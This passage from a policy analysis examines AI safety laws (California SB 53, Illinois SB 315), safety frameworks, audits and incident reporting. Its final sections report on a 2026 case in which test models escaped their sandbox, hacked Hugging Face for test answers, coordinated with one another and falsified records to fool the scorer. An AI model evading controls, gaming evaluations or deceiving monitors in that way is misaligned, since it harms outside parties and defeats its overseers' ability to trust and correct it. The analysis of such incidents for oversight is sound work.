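The dispute supports part of the defenders' case. Because OpenAI had published a framework, outsiders could identify a specific promise and ask whether the company had kept it, and OpenAI had to answer in public. But the dispute also shows how much discretion a company has when it writes a rule, interprets it and runs the tests that determine whether the rule applies. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

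The same framework came under scrutiny again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Johnston argued that the disputed safeguards should have applied even under OpenAI's interpretation, because the models reportedly operated on their own for days and so clearly had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had even reached the framework's top level, "critical", at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

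Johnston thought a plain reading supported them but saw a possible defense for OpenAI. One test for the critical level refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and it was not clear that the flaws used in the attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models had met the standard. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

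Nolan's February article described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but the July one calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI published its separate legal framework between the two articles. Nolan does not say whether this explains the difference, and a reader of both articles could not tell whether the promise to halt development has any legal force.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

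Independent reviewers have found most frameworks mediocre. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, asked seven experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. They judged safety frameworks on how well each company identifies risks, sets measurable thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility. Each reviewer chose how to weigh these factors, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the results with Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December.

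| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | A weakness reviewers named in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Retreated from its pledge to pause |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Leaders can override the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Unclear who makes safety decisions |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Does not disclose its thresholds |
| xAI | D+ | D | No defined decision-making authority |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No published framework |
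| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No published framework |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No published framework |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | No published framework |

The grades are only a rough guide. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored above zero without publishing a framework, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams. Small changes between editions may mean little, since the panel gained a member and not every reviewer graded every area. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

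The reviewers' specific criticisms are more informative than the letter grades because other people can check them against the frameworks. The most relevant criticism is that companies rarely state their danger thresholds as numbers, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The incentive argument predicts this kind of vagueness. But the Future of Life Institute says this weakness has persisted since earlier editions of its index, so SB 53 cannot be the only cause. Companies already had reasons to avoid specific commitments, including competition and real uncertainty about how to measure danger.

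The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This suggests that disclosure laws can lead companies to write more detailed frameworks, even if those frameworks contain no further commitments.

### What companies changed in 2026

Anthropic made the most prominent change on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, compare the two versions. They identify several commitments that Anthropic loosened:

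- It no longer implies that it will pause development and deployment if it cannot keep risks acceptably low.
- It now presents protection against theft of its models by state-level attackers as a recommendation for the whole industry, where it had previously committed to it.
- It no longer promises to make an "affirmative case" that it has controlled the risks once a model can do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

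Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. It also added a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, in which it must explain why it decided to go ahead with development and release. It promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

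Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead. It also said the old policy had distorted its judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger costly safeguards, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account adds to the case against relying on self-written promises, because a company can keep a precise promise on paper and still avoid its consequences by interpreting test results generously. Legal penalties could increase the pressure to do so.

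Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favorably. They point out that an escape clause in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Many readers had still taken the pledge to pause as firm, and Anthropic had not corrected them. The old pledge was therefore falsely reassuring, and dropping it gave the public a more accurate picture. Dropping it also meant that releasing a dangerous model would do less damage to Anthropic's reputation. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without adding the new reports.

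The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. It says Google DeepMind "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, though the company added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use. Meta described its risks in more detail but retreated from its commitment to pause.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework before SB 53 became law. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

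SB 53 would have permitted all of these changes, even to a legally binding framework, as long as the company justified them honestly. Anthropic's justification, that it could not reasonably pause alone, would presumably have been enough.

### Whether the penalty can deter a breach

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies the law targets. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours. Gallagher reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue. At that rate, it would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

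A company deciding whether to break its framework would also consider the chance of getting caught. Its expected penalty is the chance that the attorney general wins a case, multiplied by the number of violations and the fine for each. If that chance is 10% and a court would impose the maximum fine of $1 million for each of five violations, the expected penalty is $500,000.

Suppose that skipping a promised test lets the company release a model one week earlier. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If the early release raised that week's revenue by 1%, the company would take in about $3.85 million more, nearly eight times the expected penalty. Even if only a third of that were profit, the gain would be more than twice the expected penalty. These percentages are illustrative, but the fine would have to be much larger, or detection much more likely,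 for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

The maximum penalty could depend heavily on how a court counts violations. SB 53 does not specify whether a breach that lasts three months is one violation or 90. If each day counted separately, the maximum would rise to $90 million, and a 10% chance of paying it would mean an expected penalty of $9 million, more than the gain from the early release. SB 1047 dealt with large companies more directly by linking the penalty to the cost of training the model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the penalty for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have been up to $100 million.

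A court case could also embarrass the company, worry its customers, strengthen lawsuits by injured people and encourage legislators to pass a stricter law. These consequences probably deter the largest developers more than the fine does. But like the fine, they depend on someone discovering the breach, and SB 53 does not require an audit.

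## Who checks that published safety claims are true?

SB 53 bans materially false safety claims, but it does not require anyone to check for them. A company can publish a framework and a transparency report that no outsider has compared with its internal records.

### Why an unchecked claim can reassure more than silence

When a company publishes nothing about a danger, people know they lack information. They may assume the worst, and journalists or customers may ask questions. A long report with test scores and a favorable conclusion settles those questions for most readers, who rarely consider whether a careless company would have published something similar.

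An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a reader thinks that half of AI companies manage catastrophic risk carefully. Every careful company publishes a reassuring report, and so do 90% of the careless ones because nobody checks. Seeing such a report should raise the reader's confidence that a company is careful from 50% to only about 53%. But if the reader wrongly assumes that just 20% of careless companies would publish one, their confidence rises to 83%, and the extra 30 points are false reassurance.

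Now suppose an auditor blocks four out of five of the careless companies' reports. Only 18% of careless companies still publish one, so a reader who sees a report can reasonably be about 85% confident that the company is careful, even though the reports look no different.

SB 53's ban on false statements should make careless companies more hesitant, so readers have some reason to trust published safety claims. But the ban does nothing about an honest report that is wrong because the company's tests missed the danger.

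Expert readers take into account that a company's safety claims may be unchecked. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* treated the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 as moderately good news, on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst. People who hear the same claims second-hand may never see that caveat. An unchecked claim can also raise a company's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, and the public may take that grade for an independent verdict.

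### Who could catch a false claim

SB 53 leaves the job of catching false claims to four groups, none of which has a duty to look for them.

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety employees | Test results, internal debates, and whether colleagues followed the framework | Work that other teams or executives keep from them |
| Journalists and watchdog groups | Published documents and whatever their sources tell them | Redacted passages and internal records, unless someone leaks them |
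| Outside researchers | How a released model behaves | Models that only staff use and the records of the company's own tests, unless the company grants access |
| The attorney general | Complaints, employees' reports, and records the office subpoenas | Problems that nobody has given the office a reason to investigate |

Employees see the most, but SB 53's special protection covers only a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models or a contractor who tests them might notice the same problem but not qualify for that protection. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, including SB 53. However, SB 53 permits some dangerous conduct, such as releasing a model after a worrying test result, so an engineer who reported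 only the danger might have no protection. Illinois protects reports of danger better. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, amends a general whistleblower law that already covers any employee who tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety.

Journalists and watchdog groups can compare public documents, as the Midas Project did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But the group could not check the internal expert judgment that OpenAI partly relied on.

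Outside researchers can test some claims directly. If a company says its model refuses to help with biological weapons, they can try to make it help. But they usually cannot repeat the company's tests of what the model could do without its safeguards, because the company does not release a version without them. They also may not discover that a claim is false until millions of people have started using the model.

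The attorney general could see almost everything by subpoenaing a company's records, but needs a reason to open an investigation. In practice, the office depends on the other three groups to supply one. Cal OES cannot verify the confidential summaries it receives, because SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the models or the underlying tests.

### What outside reviewers found when companies let them in

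In 2026, several AI companies voluntarily showed outsiders information they had not published. The resulting reviews are the best evidence of how a company's public case for safety compares with its private records. Most came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, dated 11 February, and a revised version on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public version.

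Anthropic had also argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or its less capable models automating research and development. METR, which again saw material that the public had not, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. That does not mean METR thought the risk was high. A company can be right about a risk and still publish a poor argument for it, and most readers would struggle to tell a poor argument from a good one. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise this report too.

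Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, ran to 186 pages. It covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on LessWrong. METR reviewed the part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and published the results in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

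Anthropic claimed in a report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

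METR and Anthropic agreed about the level of risk but not about the reason for it. If safeguards keep the risk low, they might still work on a somewhat more capable model. But if the models are safe only because they cannot yet do enough damage, each improvement in their abilities removes some of that protection.

The withheld examples support the charge of false reassurance more directly than anything else in SB 53's first year. According to METR, someone who read only the public version would have been overconfident in Anthropic's monitoring. This could happen without Anthropic lying, since companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold details of how they monitor their models.

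This finding exists because Anthropic published the risk report under its voluntary policy and cooperated with METR's review, which SB 53 did not require.

METR has also found a way to make redactions less misleading. Between 16 February and 16 March, it assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers could not see the redacted material, but someone outside the companies had told them whether it mattered. SB 53 does not provide for such a check on redactions.

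The weakness of voluntary review is that the company sets the terms. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They had deep access and found gaps in the monitoring. But OpenAI could have refused them, allowed less time or offered a different system for inspection. A company that expects an embarrassing review can decline it, and the public may never learn of the request.

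### What Illinois will require

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The law otherwise mostly copies SB 53, with the same computing threshold, revenue test and ten framework topics.

The company chooses the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie any part of the fee to the result.

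The auditor has to judge whether the company "has substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal risk assessments and the ban on false or misleading statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them, although some law firms say that the audit covers the whole act (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*; Cooley). An auditor might still examine how a company handled an incident, because Section 10 requires the company to follow its framework, which must explain how it identifies and responds to incidents.

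To decide whether a company complied with the ban on misleading statements, an auditor would have to compare what the company told the public about catastrophic risk with what its records show, which makes the audit more useful than a check on paperwork. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and limiting note-taking.

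The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, describe the audit's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

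Officials do not automatically see more than the public does. If they ask for the report, the company may still redact trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The audit clause does not entitle them to an unredacted copy. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one anyway, perhaps during a lawsuit, because the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests.

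A company that skips the audit, breaks its framework or makes a prohibited statement faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself, though it could give the attorney general the evidence to sue over the underlying breach. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who overlooks a breach or conceals it.

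Law firms also disagree about the dates. Cooley says the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, but the act takes effect a year earlier and delays only some duties until 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gets this right but says that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 7 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* and Levi and colleagues give 6 July. The table lists the Illinois dates and those in two California laws on auditors.

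| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 takes effect, and large developers must register with the state | |
| 1 January 2028 | Duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin | Deadline for rules on designating verification bodies |
| 1 January 2029 | First yearly state report on incidents is due | Deadline for the register of auditors, and unregistered audits become illegal |

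A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

Californians will be able to read these reports too. The two states' laws require frameworks on the same topics, so a company will probably write one framework for both. If an Illinois auditor found that the company had broken that framework, California's attorney general could use the finding as a reason to investigate under SB 53.

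### What California added in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, two bills on AI auditors became law in California, but neither restores the audit requirement that legislators removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

The first, SB 813, creates a voluntary scheme. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" and how the state can suspend or end that status. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems, and it proposes its own tests and methods. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organizations.

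An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for systems that go well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a commission of seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI. The enacted law has no commission. California will approve the examiners, but the law does not tell the agency to publish a safety standard for models.

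Approved organizations must report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and any changes to their applications, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

A company might still want an assessment for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 treats an audit under a recognized standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This rewards companies that seek a rigorous audit, but also those that look for a lenient one.

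SB 813 could itself reassure people too much. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that California was "taking the lead on assessing AI's safety risks". But the law does not require anyone to assess any model. Legislators foresaw part of the problem and ordered the agency to state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria does not amount to endorsing any AI system.

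The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

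An earlier version of the rule on changing jobs would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company next year still has a reason not to offend it.

### Auditing a weak framework

Critics of compliance audits point out that a company can pass one by promising very little. In the earlier example of two equally dangerous models, a compliance auditor would report Company A for cutting short the testing it had promised. The auditor would probably find that Company B, which promised only "appropriate safeguards", had substantially complied. Company B could then advertise a clean audit, which would reassure customers more than its framework did. Such audits would give companies another reason to make vague promises.

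Supporters can partly answer this criticism by pointing out that an auditor who compares published claims with internal records can catch lies and broken promises that the public would never otherwise discover, even if the framework is weak. The Illinois report must also explain the audit's methods and assess the company's internal controls, so a careful reader could see how little a clean result meant. But many customers and legislators will read only the summary, which the company writes itself.

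A compliance audit would also miss much of what METR found. METR's main criticism was that Anthropic's evidence could not support a confident conclusion. If Anthropic made its claims in good faith and on reasonable grounds, it would not have broken the Illinois ban on misleading statements, and an auditor could report full compliance.

The remedy is to have someone judge whether the company's precautions are good enough. The committee's analysis quotes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026, under which developers would have to give independent evaluators their unredacted risk reports and access to their most capable models. The evaluators would publish their views on whether the evidence was adequate and the redactions appropriate, and say whether they disagreed with the company about the level of risk. Anthropic already allows reviews like this, so the rule would burden it less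 than some of its competitors. Under a draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed organizations would assess twice a year the adequacy of each large developer's framework and the developer's compliance.

An older example in the committee's analysis shows why it helps to look beyond compliance. In the 1980s, American Airlines let other airlines use its computer program for booking flights. Auditors examined what the program did and found that it put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. They could not have learned this by checking whether American had followed its own policies.

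However, adequacy is harder to judge than compliance. Two competent evaluators might disagree about whether three days of testing is enough, and without an agreed standard a company could hire the more lenient one. The Illinois act avoids some of this difficulty by requiring a narrower assessment, but the result is less informative.

### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the company picks its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire it the next year. The state bans fees that depend on the result, so a company cannot offer a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still expect to lose the client if its report is harsh. SB 813 also lets verification organizations charge the companies they assess market rates.

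Companies have a legal reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which lets people keep some communications with their lawyers confidential. The Illinois audit clause does not mention privilege, so a company might argue that an auditor cannot see a safety assessment it prepared with its lawyers.

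A two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the payment problem is serious but fixable (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

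Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, so repeat measurements would not expose a lenient AI auditor as reliably. But a state could copy the other two reforms by charging each developer a fee and assigning the auditor itself. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering SB 315, so it has a way to collect the money. In its proposal, Anthropic likewise suggests government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of the companies they review.

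### Whether enough auditors exist

Few organizations have all the skills needed to audit frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to narrow the pool of auditors considerably at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. If they are right, the "generally accepted auditing standards" that Illinois requires auditors to follow do not yet exist for frontier AI.

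A shortage of qualified auditors could make audits misleading as well as slow. A firm with little technical expertise might check that each required document exists and has the right headings, then certify compliance without understanding the tests those documents describe. Its report could look as authoritative as one from a team that had examined the model.

Supporters answer that a legal requirement creates the demand auditors need before they invest in staff and training. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build expertise. Because the audit duty covers only a few companies, a handful of competent firms might be enough. METR's reviews show that at least one organization can already assess a developer's safety case in depth, though assessing an argument about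 risk is different from certifying compliance with a statute.

The trade groups' complaint is also a reason to build the auditing profession first, as SB 813 and AB 1405 attempt to do. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits in California was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply and how auditors' independence is protected. But the Illinois audits begin a year before California has to open its register. The first auditors will have to work out their own methods while being paid by the companies they audit, and Illinois has no licensing body to discipline auditors who do poor work.

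## Does the law bring dangerous events to light? The July 2026 OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test of hacking skills left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do, but nobody had told them to attack a real company.

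The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, and the attack injured no one.

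The public learned about the incident in stages, none of which SB 53 required.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | The models had also used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI, at a security conference | The models had coordinated with one another |
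| 26 August | OpenAI | A technical report, including earlier warning signs |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research | A separate analysis of how the models behaved |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the gap between the first two dates. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the models' activity, and the next day they connected it to the attack on Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion on its own. It also reports that an OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not realize how much the models were communicating with one another. The public did not learn of the May warning until August.

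### The three kinds of incident that require harm

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the July event fits none of those.

The law requires a developer to tell the state about the theft of a model's weights only if someone is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of OpenAI's best model in July and nobody was hurt, OpenAI could lawfully have kept the theft from the state.

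Another of SB 53's criteria applies when a catastrophic risk materializes. The July event resembled two of the dangers on the law's list, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But it fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The clause on loss of control has a lower threshold, requiring only one injury. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models for days, but the clause does not apply without an injury.

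Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI object that governments would want to know about such dangers before mass harm occurs. An event that kills dozens of people will become known whether or not a company reports it, so a duty to report is most useful when the harm is still small or has not happened yet.

### The clause on deception

The only other provision that might require a report is SB 53's clause on deception, which applies only if all of its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude from its wording that the July event might meet some of these conditions but less clearly all of them.

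**Deception of the developer.** The models got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define for an AI system, especially if it depends on intentions. The models may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

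In August, an analysis by METR and Redwood Research found that models had falsified some records of their work to conceal cheating but "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" (summarized in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The models were mostly trying to fool the program that scored the test. A lawyer for the state could argue that deceiving a company's scoring program is a way of deceiving the company, and OpenAI could answer that this is not necessarily so.

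The clause covers a model that uses deception to subvert controls or monitoring. The block on internet access was plainly a control, but the models defeated it by exploiting software flaws, which is closer to breaking in than to deceiving anyone. The falsified records are better evidence that the clause applies, if a court counts the scoring program or the activity logs as monitoring. Some attempts at falsification failed, though the clause arguably covers failed attempts too.

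The easiest of the four conditions to satisfy is that the deception occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, which is narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking within a controlled environment, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that it planned for an attack on a real company. The contrary argument is that a company that turns off safeguards and asks a model to hack should expect some deception.

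Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to meet. Autonomous hacking increases the harm a model could do, but so do most improvements in AI, and this event caused limited financial loss and no injury. OpenAI could also argue that the test conditions were unusual. After the incident, it found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

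OpenAI's other statements support the opposite view. It called the event a "warning shot" and said that capable AI agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". If a company says its models have shown for the first time that they can evade control and attack outsiders, and the law lists those same dangers as sources of catastrophic risk, it is hard to argue that the event showed no increase in risk.

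A court could reasonably rule either way. OpenAI's candor in August strengthened the case for reporting, but it still depends on a broad reading of deception. The clause also applies only to frontier models, and OpenAI has not said whether the models involved passed the computing threshold.

This uncertainty is a defect in a reporting rule. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer without the facts a report would give them. In practice, the company alone makes the first judgment about whether the conditions for reporting are met. If it decides that one is missing, officials may never learn of the event or be able to question the decision. Arnold and Llerena note that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, so the gap extends beyond California.

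They propose instead that developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose security failures. An agency would refine the list by regulation. Such a rule would probably have covered the internet access in May. With SB 53's 15-day deadline, a report would have reached the state by mid-June, more than three weeks before the models broke into Hugging Face. Cal OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests, but it could have asked questions or warned other agencies.

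### The hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His quoted remark does not specify which condition for reporting was unmet. METR and Redwood Research published most of the evidence on deception 16 days after he testified.

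The hearing's background paper describes SB 53 as requiring reports of incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits the deception clause, the only one that could have applied to the OpenAI incident. Legislators who relied on this description may have thought it was easier to decide whether the incident had to be reported than it was.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She complained that the legislature could not tell, seven months after the law took effect, but she did not accuse any company of breaking it. If a company sends Cal OES no incident reports, it may have had no reportable incident or it may have concealed one.

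A Cal OES spokesperson defended the law to Mission Local, saying it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is sensible because technology companies suffer many minor intrusions, and a small office that received a report on each could miss the serious ones. A very broad reporting duty could also penalize companies for testing thoroughly, since those that look harder for dangerous behavior find more to report.

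However, hardly anyone was asking for reports on every intrusion. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which an outsider attacks the company, this one involved the company's own models escaping its control and attacking an outsider. That is one of the dangers legislators had in mind when they wrote SB 53. Arnold and Llerena propose limiting the burden by keeping reports short and allowing more time for those that are not urgent. SB 53 already requires so little in a report that a wider definition of a reportable incident would add little to companies' burden.

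Governor Newsom's spokesperson added that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's required yearly review concerns which models and developers it covers. Changing what counts as an incident would require new legislation.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident because there were several ways to trigger the bill's requirements. The bill's text mostly supports his claim with respect to reporting.

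SB 1047 defined an AI safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through any of several listed causes, including a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The July event fits both of these descriptions well, and neither requires deception or injury.

Wiener is probably right, but under SB 1047 OpenAI could still have argued that a break-in with limited losses did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. SB 1047 also used the same computing threshold as SB 53.

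The deadline was much shorter too. According to Inside Global Tech's summary, the bill gave a developer 72 hours to tell the attorney general after learning of an incident or forming a reasonable belief that one had occurred. This would have made little difference for the July attack, since OpenAI went public a day after it made the connection. It could have mattered for the internet access in May. If OpenAI's team had recognized that as a critical failure of controls, the attorney general would have heard about it by early June. But the team's warning did not reach the right people at OpenAI, and a legal deadline would have helped only if it had led the company to pass such warnings on.

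Reporting an incident is also different from preventing it. SB 1047's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk did not apply to use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", and the July event happened during an evaluation. The bill's other duties, such as the yearly audit, might have exposed the weak test environment earlier, but the bill did not guarantee this.

Wiener had also defended SB 53 in July, telling KQED that the law was still strong, though he did not consider the work finished.

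### The same incident under European law

The European Union's AI Act has a broader reporting duty. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (AI Act, quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Serious incidents include those that cause one person's death, serious harm to someone's health or serious harm to property (DLA Piper, 2025). The definition has no equivalent of California's $1 billion figure and does not require deception.

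Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it.

| | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
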